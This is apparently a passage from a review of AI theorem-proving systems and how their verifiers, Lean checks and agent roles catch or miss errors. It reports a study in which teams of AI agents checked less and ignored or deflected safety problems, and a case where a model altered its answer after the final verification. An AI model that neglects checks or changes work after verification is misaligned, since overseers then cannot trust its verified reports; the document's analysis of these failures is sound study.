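Developers have found several ways to test a statement. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean certifies what it can, and a judge assesses faithfulness, including whether the formal proof follows the original strategy without new assumptions. Theo, the system behind *Beyond the Library*, tests each new definition by trying to prove simple facts about it. For example, if someone defined an even number as twice a *positive* whole number, the attempt to prove "0 is even" would fail and reveal the error.

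Theo also removes the comments from the Lean code and has a model translate it back into English without seeing the original. Another model then compares the translation with the original. Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from a set of university competition problems that came with formal statements, at about $5 each. When used on research papers, it revealed a gap in a published proof by applying the definitions literally.

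These tests compare the formal statement with a text, and the text may be wrong too. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 in the database, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then realised that Erdős's wording there didn't express what he meant. Joseph Myers, in a February 2026 discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), says that formal proof would help to separate Aletheia's 137 flawed solutions from the 63 technically correct ones, but would help much less in deciding whether those 63 had proved anything interesting.

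The few lines that state the theorem are especially important in a large formal proof. The Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force is about 230,000 lines long. According to Shurui Liu, the dispute that followed was partly about whether the formal statement of the theorem matched the informal one.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a related problem, the "completeness blind spot". A program can confirm that x = 2 solves x² = 4 by substituting it, but that check can't reveal that −2 is missing. Yin argues that Lean doesn't remove this blind spot when a language model writes the statements, because the model also determines which cases they cover.

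Systems that translate and check each step separately can miss a forgotten case, but this isn't a limit of Lean itself. If an equation has solutions other than 2, Lean will accept a proof that 2 is a solution but reject a proof that it is the only one. Turing Agent's test of each split catches a forgotten case in the same way. Lean can enforce completeness only if the statement to be proved requires it. For a medical diagnosis or a server fault, nobody can list every possible cause in advance, so a check can confirm the proposed explanation without ruling out one that no one has thought of.

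### Does the separation itself help?

Many of these systems did better than a model working alone, but their developers usually changed several things at once.

| Comparison | Simpler set-up | More structure | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think on the same base model | Lower scores | Higher scores at similar computing cost | Prompts and a reviser |
| Rethlas and Danus on the matroid problem | No accepted proof in three runs | Accepted proof in about five days | Seven parallel workers, and consultations with a stronger model |
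| Majority vote and OSVerify on Hard2Verify | 69.2% of invalid proofs rejected | 84.7% | Little, since the model was the same and OSVerify also won at equal token budgets |

Rethlas, Danus's predecessor, had one generator and one verifier, and it failed on the matroid problem, whose proof needed 664 facts. Since both systems used the same verifier, this failure can't show what the verifier contributes. It is evidence that the graph, the parallel search, the consultations or the extra computing time helped Danus, but one problem can't show which. Running Danus with a verifier that accepts everything would test the verifier's contribution more directly, but Liu and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Sun claims that an ablation, a comparison with parts of the method removed, shows the step-level constraints to be indispensable, but results on 21 proofs can only suggest this.

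Competition results support the same conclusion. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the technical report on Rethlas, cites a loop of verification and refinement that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The loop worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, and did far better than those models did without it. Another open-source system, *QED* (2026), produced complete solutions to 5 of 18 research projects, but without a comparison this is little evidence that the system's structure helped.

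A stronger model can provide much of the same benefit. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove theorems from recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone proved 30.3%, and Colosseum, a Google scaffold that combined it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, proved 71%. But GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% without Colosseum. Another Gemini model graded the proofs with access to the published ones, and it agreed with experts a little over 90% of the time, so the 3-point difference between Colosseum and GPT-5.6 Pro is too small to be meaningful. Colosseum's 41-point gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be grading noise, though some of it may come from the second model and from more computing. OpenAI's unit distance proof also shows that structure isn't always necessary, since it needed no surrounding software to organise the search.

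Yin built verification into systems for mathematics and for code generation, but accuracy didn't improve in either. The verifier passed all 42 of its test cases. However, it checked only what the language model sent it. Sometimes the model had split the problem wrongly, and sometimes it changed the final answer after the last check. Similarly, a calculator could have confirmed that 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18 for the pupil who measured carpet by adding up the four sides, even though the pupil needed the area. A verifier can't catch errors in claims it never receives, which is a good reason to have Lean check the split, or to send Danus's finished manuscript back to the verifier.

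Dividing the work can also make each agent less careful. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who might also deal with it. Agents in teams checked less and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

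A worker that relies on a verifier and becomes careless can cancel the verifier's benefit. Suppose a careful worker's claims are right half the time, and a verifier's acceptance triples the odds that a claim is right, as in the earlier example. Accepted claims are then right 75% of the time. If the worker becomes careless and only a quarter of its claims are right, acceptance raises the odds from 1:3 to 1:1. Accepted claims are then right half the time, the same as the careful worker's claims without a verifier.

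Srinivasan and colleagues' remedies resemble this design, so this doesn't refute it. In Danus, only the verifier decides what counts as a fact, and the software enforces this by giving each role different tools. The main agent can't submit a fact, and a worker can't accept one. Similarly, a claim's author can't promote it in Gilda and Gilda's scaffold. In mutual critique, all the agents share the decision. But Danus's workers are also told to trust every accepted fact without deriving it again, so if the verifier is wrong, no one else is responsible for catching the error until an expert reads the manuscript.

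That reading is the largest burden the developers report. Liu and colleagues say that experts typically needed a week or two to check results that Danus had produced in a day or two. Machine time ranged from about ninety minutes for a problem on the growth of a number sequence to about five days for the matroid theorem. Pharos, a successor to Danus, found a new algebraic proof of a known theorem in just under 20 hours, using less than twice the weekly usage limit of a Pro subscription. The final proof used only 4 of the 273 facts that Pharos had accepted.
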